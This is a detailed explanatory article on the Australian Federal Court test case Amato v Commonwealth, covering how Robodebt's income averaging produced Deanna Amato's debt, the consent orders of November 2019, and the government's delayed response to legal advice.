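# Amato v Commonwealth and the end of Robodebt income averaging in 2019

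## What was income averaging, and how did it produce Deanna Amato's debt?

*Amato v Commonwealth* was a Federal Court of Australia test case about the partly automated scheme known as Robodebt, through which the federal government raised debts against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to November 2019. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought the case for Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund to one of these debts. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, by consent and without a trial, that the government had made no valid demand for the money. The outcome mattered beyond her case because the government had used the same method, income averaging, against roughly 433,000 people, raising debts that Justice Murphy (2021) put at no less than $1.763 billion in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

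The problem with income averaging began with a mismatch between two kinds of record. For payments such as Austudy (for full-time students aged 25 or older), Youth Allowance and Newstart (then the main unemployment payment), what Centrelink, the government's welfare payments agency, owed a person each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, which they had to report. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), by Amato's barristers, describes the Austudy calculation as a maximum fortnightly rate minus an "income reduction" based mainly on what the student earned in those 14 days. Somebody who earned a good wage until January and very little afterwards could therefore get help from February.

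The Australian Taxation Office (ATO), by contrast, held totals. Employers reported how much they had paid each worker during all or part of a financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June in Australia, but they did not have to give dates more specific than the year itself. A total of $25,000 does not show whether the money came in evenly or in one busy summer. The two records also measured slightly different things. ATO data covered what an employer paid in the year, while Centrelink wanted to know what the person had earned, so wages earned in late June but paid in July fell into different years.

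Income averaging filled this gap by assuming that a person earned the same amount every fortnight. It divided the person's total income by the number of days in the employment period, multiplied the result by 14, and treated the answer as their income for each fortnight of that period. For a full year, this meant one twenty-sixth of the annual total each fortnight. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme, contrasts this assumption with the widely varying incomes that many recipients actually had. Despite the "robo" in the scheme's nickname, the calculation involved no machine learning, but computers made it possible to apply it to a very large number of old records.

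### The earlier practice

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), an article by Amato's lawyers. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer or bank for the person's earnings in each fortnight. Centrelink decided whether it had overpaid the person only after these checks. The process was slow, and staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the best odds of a real overpayment.

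The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officers had used averaging before the scheme in limited circumstances, often with the recipient agreeing that the average matched their actual earnings. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints that part of the findings. Robodebt made averaging the default method. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and Amato's lawyers put the new pace at 20,000 potential debts a week.

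### From data match to demand

Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for its staff, lists four versions of the scheme. Amato's debt came from the third, the Employment Income Confirmation program, which the Department of Human Services (Centrelink's parent, later Services Australia) ran from February 2017. Lawyers for both sides described how the program worked in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), and human officers had a larger part in it than the name "Robodebt" suggests.

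The process began with a data match. The department added up what a person's employers had paid over the financial year, multiplied the total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefits (25 per cent for three months), and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Even this screening step assumed steady earnings. If the figures differed, the department sent a registered letter to the last address it held, warning that it might apply the tax office's dates and income to the person's record. If Australia Post reported the letter delivered and 28 days passed without a reply, a compliance officer took over the file.

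The officer followed a detailed script. Software spread the total evenly over the employment period, replaced the reported income with the average, and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. If this produced a provisional debt of more than $50, the officer searched the file for an explanation, such as an earlier debt for the same period or payslips that Centrelink had already checked. The instructions allowed the officer to treat averaged ATO data as suitable information, but not the income that the person had reported at the time, unless somebody had verified it.

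The department then tried twice to telephone the person. If nobody answered, or the person did not explain the difference, the officer treated the averaged figure as accurate enough to establish a debt. If the person had not supplied the information, the officer also added a 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee". About 72 per cent of debts in the first version of Robodebt carried this penalty. The department then sent the person a demand for payment.

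The department deducted the money from the payments of people who still received a benefit. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment arrangement. If they did not, a debt collector could contact them, or they could lose a tax refund through a garnishee notice. Such a notice orders a third party that holds a person's money, here the tax office, to pay it to a creditor. Much of the garnishee process was automated. When a person with a flagged debt lodged a tax return and was due a refund, the tax office's system alerted the department's system, which sent back the amount to take.

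No one in this sequence had to find out what the person had earned in a particular fortnight. This is why Amato's lawyers wrote that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, since recipients had to show that the government had not overpaid them.

Few recipients could easily do so. The reviews went back five years or more, but the department, at least when the scheme began, told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. According to Victoria Legal Aid, people who disputed a debt were often told that Centrelink would not reconsider it until they produced payslips or bank statements.

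Not replying also counted against people, even though the department's 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Some people who did reply, using the early online version, confirmed their annual total because it was correct, and the system averaged it into a debt without having warned them. Throughout this period the department had the legal power to get fortnightly figures from employers and banks, as it had done for years. A separate power to demand statements from former recipients reached back only 13 weeks, and Amato's barristers argued that the letters were in effect a way around that limit.

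### Averaging a changing income

Suppose someone works full time for 16 fortnights at $2,000 each, then studies and works casually for 10 fortnights at $350 each. Their income for the year is $32,000 plus $3,500, or $35,500. That averages about $1,365 a fortnight over the year, nearly four times what they earned in each of the low-income fortnights.

The errors cancel out over the whole year. The average is about $635 too low in each of the 16 good fortnights and about $1,015 too high in each of the 10 lean ones, and both sets of errors total roughly $10,154. But the person received a benefit only in the lean fortnights. There is no payment to recalculate for the other 16, so the debt calculation includes only the overestimates of income.

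If the benefit in this example were $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $350, the person's true income would entitle them to the full $600. Using averaged income would cut the entitlement by about $508, to $92. Over ten fortnights, that would produce a debt of nearly $5,100, even though the person had reported every dollar correctly.

Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady and the employer's dates are exact, but this was rare among the people it was applied to. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government payment data for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that only around 5 per cent of Newstart and Austudy recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. More than 80 per cent of people with variable incomes had periods when they were over $200 a fortnight above or below their own average. Students were especially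 exposed because the Australian academic year starts more than halfway through the tax year, so an annual total doesn't show a move from a job to a course.

### Amato's debt

Amato worked for one employer, Well Baked Cafe Pty Ltd, throughout the 2011–12 financial year, at first full time. In February 2012 she began a full-time course at Swinburne University of Technology and switched to casual work. She reported her earnings to Centrelink, which paid her $2,882.20 in Austudy in June for the six fortnights from 4 April to 26 June 2012. (Her written submissions refer to five fortnights, but the dates span 84 days.) She stopped receiving payments in July 2014, so she did not have to tell Centrelink when she moved out of her home in Northcote, Melbourne, around October that year.

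In August 2017 the department received ATO data showing that she had earned $24,811 from Well Baked in 2011–12, over an employment period of 366 days. It divided the earnings by the number of days to get $67.79 a day, then multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. Her lawyers said this overstated her earnings almost fourfold for the six fortnights, which would put her real earnings at around $250 a fortnight. The department's debt figures imply that, on $949.05 a fortnight, she would have qualified for only about $63 of Austudy, rather than the roughly $480 she received.

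Amato knew nothing of this, because the department was sending its letters to an address in Northcote. Australia Post reported that the first letter, dated 19 September 2017, was delivered. The second came back on 10 October marked "return to sender". The department kept using the address and had sent eight letters there by the end of August 2018.

On the morning of 27 February 2018, a compliance officer ran the provisional calculation. About three minutes later, the officer rang Amato's mobile and left a message asking her to call back. The department's notes do not record any mention of a debt in the message. A second call the next morning also went unanswered, and the note on her file, which Victoria Legal Aid quoted to the court, reads: "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". Less than an hour after the second call, an officer applied the averaged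 figure and concluded that she owed the money.

Published accounts give the debt as either $3,215.38 or $2,754 because, according to the agreed facts, the department revised it. The first demand, dated 2 March 2018, was for $3,215.38, made up of $2,924.28 in supposedly overpaid Austudy and a penalty of $291.10. Even without the penalty, this was more than Centrelink had paid her for the period, because the calculation included a fortnight, from 21 March to 3 April 2012, for which she had received nothing. When Amato telephoned about the debt in February 2019, an officer found and corrected that mistake but left the averaging in place. The new demand, dated 6 March 2019, was for $2,754.82, made up of $2,504.42 in Austudy and a fee of $250.40.

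Accounts of when the government took the refund also differ. Victoria Legal Aid's *'It felt like guilty until proven innocent'* (2019), the statement that announced the case, gives January 2019, while its *Explainer* (2019), published five months later, gives 2018. The *Explainer* is right. According to the facts that the Australian Government Solicitor filed, the Commonwealth (the federal government as a party to the case) took the whole refund of $1,709.87 on 3 September 2018. Amato found out from her accountant on or about 25 January 2019.

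She gave the department her new address through the government's online portal on 13 September 2018, ten days after it took the money. None of the earlier letters was available there, and the department did not resend them or try to reach her at the new address. It did not ask her employer and her bank about her earnings until June 2019, after she had sued. Their information reduced the supposed overpayment to $1.48.

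## How did the case reach the Federal Court, and what did the orders decide?

When Amato sued in June 2019, the government had been averaging incomes on a large scale for nearly four years, and no court had ruled on whether this was lawful. Some people had challenged their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which then reviewed individual welfare decisions, and many of them had won. But the AAT's rulings did not bind the government in other people's cases, so the department could keep averaging incomes after losing.

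By 30 May 2017 the AAT had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made five decisions that year explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* dates the first to 8 March 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported that the Royal Commission later counted 431 cases in which the AAT was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, though the Department of Social Services page gives 424. The AAT accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the commission found that those decisions had not considered the provisions and principles that might make it unlawful.

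The department did not appeal Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed, though an appeal could have taken the question to a court. The lack of appeals also kept the rulings out of public view. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the AAT's successor publish first-instance welfare decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. Murphy thought the Commonwealth could have avoided much of the hardship by following the decisions or appealing them.

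Individual challenges were unlikely to stop the scheme by themselves. Only 1.1 per cent of debts went through a formal internal review. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), Carney put the share of unlawful debts that the AAT dealt with at 0.05 per cent. The commission's 431 cases amount to about one for every 1,000 of the roughly 433,000 people affected. Victoria Legal Aid concluded that it needed a ruling from a superior court.

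### Two debts that shrank in court

Its first client to seek one was Madeleine Masterton, who had been studying and working part time during the period under review. In June 2018 Centrelink had raised a debt of $3,725.04 against her and added a 10 per cent penalty. In February 2019 her lawyers applied to the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. They asked the court to declare the demand and the penalty unlawful.

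Within a week, Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. At the first case management hearing, the Commonwealth asked for time to recalculate it again. This time it dropped averaging, accepted the income Masterton had originally declared, and found no debt. Compliance officers had to disregard that kind of figure unless somebody had verified it. The Commonwealth then argued that without a debt there was no longer a "justiciable matter", meaning a live dispute for the court to resolve.

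If that argument was right, the government could indefinitely prevent a court from ruling on income averaging by recalculating the debt of anyone who sued. The court never ruled on the argument. Victoria Legal Aid filed Amato's application on 6 June 2019, and Masterton's case was put on hold until the result. Masterton later discontinued her case, and the Commonwealth paid her costs.

Amato was already repaying her debt when she sued. In April 2019 the department had told her that she still owed $1,116.71, including interest, and she had agreed to pay by instalments. On 9 July, without telling her, the department used its legal powers to demand information from her employer and her bank, and both had replied by 23 July. On 21 August an official recalculated her Austudy for each fortnight.

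The $1.48 overpayment came from a single fortnight. Centrelink had paid Amato $3.81 too little in the next fortnight and the correct amount in the four after that. The official also found that Centrelink should have paid her $482.83 for the fortnight beginning 21 March 2012, which the department had mistakenly included in its first demand. Overall, Centrelink had underpaid her by $485.16. The letter telling Amato the result mentioned only the $1.48, which the department waived. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the underpayment was discovered through a freedom of information request.

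A week after the recalculation, the Commonwealth repaid $1,769.87, made up of the tax refund and $60 in instalments. Amato, like Masterton, now had no debt to contest, but she still had a claim for interest. The Commonwealth had held her refund from 3 September 2018 to 28 August 2019, and her barristers cited earlier tax cases in which courts had accepted that they could award interest on money repaid after a claim began. They argued that the court would have to decide whether the debt, the penalty and the garnishee notice were lawful before it could rule on the interest, even though the interest claim was worth less than $100. The court listed the case for a final hearing in December.

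### The arguments

Victoria Legal Aid filed Amato's submissions on 11 November. Her barristers included Peter Hanks QC, one of the administrative law experts who had publicly questioned the scheme's legality. The sides agreed on most of the facts. The Commonwealth admitted that it had calculated the debt solely from averaged ATO data and had excluded the fortnightly income that Amato reported in 2012.

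The legal challenge to averaging began with two sections of the *Social Security Act 1991*. Under section 1222A, an overpayment is a debt to the Commonwealth "if, and only if" a provision of the Act expressly makes it one. Section 1223(1) does this when somebody receives a payment to which they were "not entitled". Neither section mentions a decision by an official, and no court had considered in detail how they worked. The barristers therefore relied on *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 case about an earlier version of the law. The court in that case held that an official had to determine that a debt existed before trying to recover it, rejecting the government's argument that the debt provision was "self-operating".

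The barristers argued that such a determination needed a rational basis, which averaged data could not provide. Nothing suggested that Amato had earned the same amount throughout the year, and this was unlikely because she had been a full-time student for only part of it.

The barristers also pointed to rules in which Parliament had allowed Centrelink to spread income over longer periods. Some covered lump sums and leave payments. Another let Centrelink average certain earnings of pensioners, but its explanatory memorandum said the rule was not intended "to spread casual earnings over a period greater than a fortnight". They argued that Parliament had expressly allowed averaging where it wanted it, and had not done so for debts like Amato's.

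The Commonwealth's defence relied partly on Amato's silence. It contended that because she had not answered the letters and calls, the officers could infer that she "did not dispute" the averaged figure, and could then form the opinion that she owed the debt. Her barristers replied that she had not disputed the figure because she did not know about it, and that the inference reversed the burden of proof.

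Tax law puts taxpayers in a similar position. A notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of what a person owes, except in special proceedings where the taxpayer can prove otherwise. But the Social Security Act did not make a demand for a welfare debt conclusive evidence that the person owed it. The barristers argued that section 1229, under which the department sent these demands, only required it to notify people of debts that already existed.

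Under section 1228B, the penalty applied only if the debt arose because the person had failed to provide income information that social security law required, or had knowingly or recklessly provided false information. The department had added the penalty because Amato did not respond to its letters, but these were not formal notices under the legislation, so nobody had a legal duty to answer them. A failure to reply in 2017 also could not have caused an overpayment in 2012.

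The Commonwealth defended the penalty on a different ground. It argued that, on the information the officers had, the debt arose because Amato had knowingly or recklessly misreported her income. Her barristers pointed to the August review, which had found her entitled to the Austudy she received. They also noted that the Commonwealth denied there had been a "debt due to the Commonwealth" for the purposes of the penalty but insisted there was one for the garnishee notice, an inconsistency they called "perplexing".

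Section 1230C allowed the Commonwealth to take the tax refund through a garnishee notice only if it had first tried another method of recovery, such as an instalment plan, and could establish that the person had failed to enter into a reasonable repayment arrangement or to keep to one. The department had written to Amato about repayment at an address from which one of its letters had already come back. Her barristers argued that she could not have "failed" to arrange repayment of a debt she had never heard of, and that the department at least had to show that she knew about it.

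### What the court ordered

The hearing never took place. On 19 November, after the government had received legal advice, the department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. On 25 November, the week before the hearing was due, the Commonwealth sent the court a letter of concession. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the Commonwealth conceded that it had acted unlawfully by raising Amato's debt through averaging, adding the penalty based on the information it had, and seizing her refund when there was no lawful basis for the debt.

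On 27 November Justice Jennifer Davies made consent orders, orders whose terms both parties have agreed. The most important was a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position between the parties. The court declared that the demand for payment was not validly made because the information before the decision-maker could not satisfy them that Amato owed a debt, within the scope of sections 1222A and 1223(1), in the amount alleged.

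The court also declared that the garnishee notice for the tax refund was "not a lawfully issued notice", as quoted in Mondaq's *Robodebt a government automated debt recovery system is unlawful federal court rules*. It ordered the Commonwealth to pay Amato's legal costs and $92.06 in interest, about 5.5 per cent a year on the money the Commonwealth had taken.

Notes attached to the orders gave the reasons for them. An officer could demand the money only if satisfied that Amato had received a payment to which she was not entitled. The officer's calculation assumed that she had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. According to the notes, as quoted in The Canberra Times, there was "no probative material" to support this assumption, meaning nothing that tended to prove it. The income she had reported at the time indicated that her earnings were uneven. The conclusion that she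 owed the debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", because nothing before the officer could support it.

The legal meaning of "irrational" is narrower than the everyday one. In judicial review, a court does not generally ask whether an official got the facts right, but it can ask whether the evidence could logically support the conclusion. The decision to raise Amato's debt failed this test on the day the officer made it, long before anyone calculated the $1.48. It would have failed even if her payslips had later revealed a real overpayment. The court therefore declared only that the Commonwealth had no valid basis for demanding this amount, not that she had never owed it anything.

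The penalty was invalid because there was no debt to add it to. A separate reason, given in the notes, was that the officer did not have enough material to conclude that the conditions for a penalty were met. The garnishee notice was invalid because the Commonwealth had no debt to collect, which was also the basis for the interest.

Some of Amato's arguments therefore remained unresolved. The court did not have to decide how hard the department must try to contact someone before taking their tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid's list of concessions does not include the burden of proof as a separate item either. But the Commonwealth's earlier argument about her silence was now hard to maintain because, according to the notes, there was no probative material for equal earnings "in the ATO Information or otherwise".

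### One debt or all of them?

The parties supplied this reasoning in a joint letter to the court, although The Canberra Times attributed it to Justice Davies. Nobody argued the other side at a hearing, so the judge did not have to choose between competing readings of the Act. This limits the case's value as a precedent, because later courts give less weight to a conceded point than to one a judge decided after hearing argument. The declaration also concerned a single debt, and none of the orders required the Commonwealth to cancel anyone else's.

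Victoria Legal Aid took a much broader view. In its statement on the day of the orders, *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), executive director Rowan McRae said the case had helped to clarify the law for "hundreds of thousands of Australians in the same situation". In its explainer, the organisation said that all debts based solely on averaging were unlawful and that the government should set them aside and refund any payments. By April 2020, Amato's lawyers were writing that the case had "already settled" the point.

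This overstates what the court had formally decided, but it was hard to fault as a prediction of what would happen if the government tried to defend another such debt, because very little of the reasoning was specific to Amato. Her old address, the missed calls and the extra fortnight in the first demand did not affect it. The reasoning relied on a benefit that depended on fortnightly income, an ATO total for a longer period, a lack of evidence that the person's earnings were steady, and reported income that contradicted the average.

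Debts based solely on averaging generally had all of these features. The last was almost guaranteed, because the department raised a debt only when the averaged figure differed from what the person had reported. A person who reported the same low income every fortnight would be a slightly harder case, because those reports would not show uneven earnings, but the department would still have had no evidence that the average was right. Carney (2019) wrote five days after the orders that the government would probably have to repay the money.

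The reasoning does not cover every debt that began with a data match. If a contract or payslips showed a steady wage, an officer might have had a rational basis for using an average. Victoria Legal Aid told people who had given Centrelink payslips or bank statements that the decision was unlikely to affect them. Debts based partly on averaging were less clear, and the orders in Amato's case did not deal with them.

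By 14 February 2020, when it filed its defence to a class action, the Commonwealth no longer disputed that averaged ATO data gave it no legal basis for asserting a debt. In July 2020 it made a broader admission that also covered debts based partly on averaging, unless other information could support the conclusion that the person had a consistent fortnightly income. The court made its first declaration about debts other than Amato's in June 2021, again with the Commonwealth's consent.

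## Why did the government stop averaging in November 2019?

From the outside, the government seemed to give way to Amato's lawyers within two weeks of their filing submissions on 11 November 2019. On 19 November the department told staff to stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action for other people with Robodebts. The Commonwealth conceded Amato's case on 25 November.

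The decision took much longer inside government. In March, government lawyers had warned the department about averaging, and in September the Solicitor-General, one of the Commonwealth's two chief legal officers, advised that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission later reconstructed these months from documents and witnesses' evidence, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the main dates and findings.

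### The warning in March

When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, was finishing a report on how the department had carried out his office's 2017 recommendations about Robodebt. His draft included a section on whether the scheme was legal. Renée Leon, the department's secretary (its most senior public servant), wanted it removed. She wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and suggested that his comments could influence the court in Masterton's case. He removed the section five days later.

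The Commission found that Leon had no proper basis for this assurance. The day before, she had agreed to ask the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal practice, for advice on Masterton's chances. The Commission did not accept that she was genuinely concerned about the court, and concluded that the request was meant to avoid public and political scrutiny.

Leon received the draft advice on 27 March. The government's lawyers thought Masterton had good prospects of winning on averaging, and recommended that the department consult senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. On 29 March Manthorpe sent Leon his finished report, without the part on legality, and she did not correct what she had told him. Senate inquiries could not obtain the draft advice, according to Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a parliamentary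 answer on the MP's website, and it became public only through the Royal Commission.

The department then recalculated Masterton's debt until there was nothing left to argue about, instead of conceding her case or defending averaging in front of a judge. The Commission thought that either of those courses would probably have exposed the scheme as unlawful. It called the Commonwealth's behaviour "disingenuous" but did not find bad faith on Leon's part, because she had acted on her officers' advice.

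The department followed the recommendation to consult the Solicitor-General, but it took five months to prepare and deliver the brief. Amato filed her own case during the delay.

### What the minister knew

Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for the department, received a written brief about Masterton's case on 11 June. It warned that if she won, the government would have to consider "legislative or revised administrative arrangements" for the scheme. It did not include the draft advice. Leon had noted that Robert would also need an oral briefing, which would limit the advice to a smaller group.

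That briefing took place on 4 July. Timothy Ffrench, the department's chief counsel, testified that he brought the draft advice, explained the problems it raised, and told Robert that the department was seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion. Ffrench made no record of the meeting. Robert told the Commission it would have been extraordinary for officials not to give a minister such important advice in writing. The Commission agreed that the omission was remarkable, but found that Robert had learned of the advice and its effect that day.

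Robert kept defending the scheme in public. In an interview on 31 July and again on 17 September, he claimed that 99.2 per cent of certain debts were correct. In September, he justified the figure by saying that 80 per cent of people had failed to explain their earnings satisfactorily, and that only 0.8 per cent of those cases had been overturned on appeal.

The Commission rejected this calculation in a passage reprinted by the blog North Coast Voices. The department had raised debts in about 55 per cent of the cases where it asked people to explain a discrepancy, not 80 per cent. Its officers had revised about 16 per cent of those debts after reassessment or internal review. A figure as low as 0.8 per cent was possible only by counting the debts that the AAT had changed and no others. The claim also depended on the assumption that anyone who had not appealed owed the money, although many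 people had no practical way to challenge a debt.

Robert told the Commission he had a "strong personal view" that averaging led to incorrect debts. He said he had defended it because Cabinet solidarity requires ministers to support the government's decisions in public, even when they disagree. The Commission accepted that he had to support the policy, but found that he had gone well beyond this by citing statistics he "knew could not be right".

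### Eight weeks with the Solicitor-General's opinion

The department received the Solicitor-General's opinion on 24 September, and Leon had a copy the same day. The Solicitor-General advised that averaged ATO data could not lawfully determine what somebody had been entitled to. On 11 October another barrister, advising on what this meant for the litigation, saw no "material factual difference" between Amato's circumstances and those the Solicitor-General had considered. The barrister advised that the Commonwealth did not have "a properly arguable defence" to her claim and should make every effort to resolve it.

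Robert did not learn of the opinion until 29 October, five weeks after it arrived. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, received it on 7 November. That department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had run the Department of Human Services when Robodebt began. Government rules on legal services required Leon's department to share the opinion with Campbell's. The Commission thought both Campbell's department and the minister should have received it urgently.

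Leon and Robert gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. Leon said that when she presented the opinion, Robert replied, "Legal advice is just advice." The Guardian (2023) reported that she supported this with a note she had made at the time. Robert denied making the remark and did not recall a conversation on 29 October. According to the Goulburn Post, he testified that he received the opinion on 6 November and acted at once. He said he took it to the prime minister "within hours". The Commission thought his memory of 29 October was flawed, but attached no significance to the remark.

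Their accounts of a meeting on 8 November differ more seriously. Robert's diary note records that he formally told Leon to stop using ATO data "for the sole or partial use of raising welfare debts". Leon testified that she urged him to apologise, admit the error and tell people how the government would correct it. She said he answered, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down."

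The Commission found the evidence "strongly against" Robert having given any such instruction. It thought the meeting had only discussed options and that he probably still hoped to save parts of the scheme. It suggested that one reason for not giving a clear order was that the government wanted to announce the change in the most palatable terms it could find, and staff might tell the media if they heard first. The Commission thought Robert had probably said "double down", but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts and would not admit error. It did not think he was rejecting the Solicitor-General's view.

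On 12 November, the day after Amato's lawyers filed their submissions, Robert, Leon and other officials met outside the Cabinet room before a meeting of the committee that reviews government spending. Robert asked the Attorney-General whether he agreed with the Solicitor-General, and the Attorney-General said he did. A week later, the department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging.

### What stopped on 19 November

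The instruction ended one way of proving a debt, not the whole program. The department could still compare its records with the tax office's and ask people about differences, but staff now needed further evidence of an overpayment before raising a debt. Robert called the change a "refinement". (The Guardian dates his press conference to 18 November, while the Commission puts the announcement on 19 November.)

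This word understated the change, because the department had used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts across the previous two financial years and the current one. Those figures do not separate debts based solely on averaging from debts based partly on it, and the announcement covered only the first kind. If Robert had ordered an end to "sole or partial" use on 8 November, according to his diary note, the public change was narrower than his order.

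The announcement also left people with existing debts in doubt, because it dealt with how Centrelink would calculate and pursue overpayments in future. On 27 November, the day of the orders in Amato's case, Victoria Legal Aid was still asking what would happen to debts Centrelink had already raised solely on averaging. It advised people to ring Centrelink themselves to stop their repayments or request a refund. The government did not announce general refunds until May 2020, and it closed the scheme on 30 June that year.

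### Who ended it?

Robert later claimed credit for ending the averaging. The New Daily's *Robert claims credit for Robodebt change, despite ignoring problems* (2020) quotes him as saying that he "stood in and stopped it", and reports that he described income matching as a longstanding practice. According to the Goulburn Post, he welcomed the Royal Commission's July 2023 findings as "the Minister that worked hard to get the legal advice" and close the scheme.

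The Commission had rejected that account. It found that Robert had not acted "quite as promptly as he professes", and that Leon was "in fact the first to take steps" to end the scheme. The dates partly support Robert's complaint about his own officials. He told the Commission that the department had "sat on" the legal advice, according to InQueensland's *Ex-minister tells inquiry he defended robodebt policy even when he had doubts* (2023). Eight weeks passed between the Solicitor-General's opinion and the instruction to staff, and no one told him about the opinion for the first five. That delay does not excuse his conduct after the July briefing, when he continued to vouch for the debts despite knowing that government lawyers had serious doubts.

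The Commission held Leon responsible for ensuring that the department briefed the Solicitor-General urgently, and criticised her delay in passing on the opinion. But it found no suggestion that she had delayed in bad faith. It thought her hesitation might partly reflect a culture that predated her time as secretary and discouraged officials from passing on bad news.

The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC), which oversees standards of conduct, judged her more harshly in 2024, finding that she had breached the public service code 13 times. Its *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner*, dated 13 September, groups the breaches under four findings. Two concerned her assurance to the Ombudsman and her failure to correct it. The third was that she had not ensured the department briefed the Solicitor-General quickly enough, and the fourth that she had been too slow to pass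 on the opinion and stop averaging. Leon had already left the public service, so the APSC could not penalise her, but she must disclose the findings if asked when seeking public service work in the next five years.

The fourth finding included a breach of the duty to act honestly and with integrity. This is hard to reconcile with the Royal Commission's view that the delay involved no bad faith. The APSC's inquiry considered the evidence afresh, but the APSC did not explain in its statement why the inquiry reached a different conclusion on this point.

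Leon rejected the findings the same day. In *Leon defends her actions and blasts the APSC's Robodebt finding against her*, Johnson (2024) quotes her as saying she had sought definitive advice and acted "as expeditiously as possible" to persuade a government that was "wedded to" the scheme. "When ministers delayed, I directed it be stopped," she said. The government removed her as secretary two weeks later. Martin Parkinson, a former head of the prime minister's department, said he had no doubt that her decision to end Robodebt played a very significant role in her removal.

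She also pointed out that the Royal Commission had not referred her for investigation. Johnson notes that the Commission referred to the APSC only people who still worked in the public service, which weakens this point. She could also have acted too slowly since March, even though she was the first to act against averaging in November. Her defence is strongest for the three weeks after Robert learned of the opinion, when ministers were also involved in the delay.

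Later inquiries have not settled the disagreement. Two investigations between October 2024 and April 2025 examined allegations against the Public Service Commissioner over his handling of the Robodebt inquiry and substantiated none of them, according to the APSC's *Two independent investigations affirm the conduct of the APS Commissioner*.

The referrals to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concerned the scheme's development, approval and implementation in 2015, 2017 and 2018 (NACC 2026). In its March 2026 report, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to it. Neither Leon nor Robert was among the six, so the findings do not establish who was responsible for the delays of 2019.

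### Did the test case cause the change?

Amato's submissions came too late to have persuaded the government that averaging was unlawful. By 11 November it had held the Solicitor-General's opinion for nearly seven weeks, and its counsel had advised a month earlier that it had no arguable defence to her claim. The submissions may have affected when the government stopped averaging, since they brought the December hearing closer and put the legal case against averaging before the court.

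The litigation as a whole mattered much more. The department asked for the March advice because Masterton had sued, and the lawyers who wrote it recommended seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion. The October advice then applied that opinion to Amato's claim. Without the two women's cases, the department would have had no obvious reason to seek any of this advice in 2019.

Earlier legal advice had not led the government to stop averaging. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The Commission thought the official who ordered the advice must have realised it would be highly problematic for Campbell. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and the scheme was still running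 more than a year later.

Officials could set aside a draft, but they had to respond to Amato's case, which was due for hearing in December. The Commonwealth would have had to settle, concede, or defend averaging against its own lawyers' advice. It might still have settled with Amato and kept averaging other people's incomes, much as it had tried to dispose of Masterton's case. The Solicitor-General's opinion made this much harder to justify because it covered the practice itself, not just one person's debt.

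The class action's influence is harder to assess. It threatened the Commonwealth with claims from many people at once, which gave the government another reason to stop averaging, but the March advice came long before Gordon Legal filed the case. The government said only that it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the challenges then under way. The filing and the announcement happened on the same day, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

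The influence of the Senate inquiry is even less certain. Senators kept the scheme under public scrutiny, but without the draft advice they could not show that the government's lawyers doubted averaging. The Royal Commission's report is also a limited guide to the senators' influence because parliamentary privilege restricts how a royal commission can use evidence about proceedings in Parliament.

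The department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging eight days before the Federal Court made any order. In the Prime Minister's 2023 statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Labor government that had set up the inquiry said Robodebt ended only after the court found it unlawful. That is true of the scheme's formal closure in June 2020.

The surviving records are much clearer about when the legal advice arrived than about why ministers and officials waited to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published the Solicitor-General's opinion in its *Document library*. For the July briefing and the meeting on 8 November, the Commission had to rely heavily on what participants remembered more than three years later, along with a diary note whose main claim it did not believe.

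## How did the concession lead to refunds and compensation?

The orders of 27 November 2019 gave money only to Amato. Other people with averaging-based debts depended on *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the class action that Gordon Legal had filed eight days earlier. The first applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than $14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

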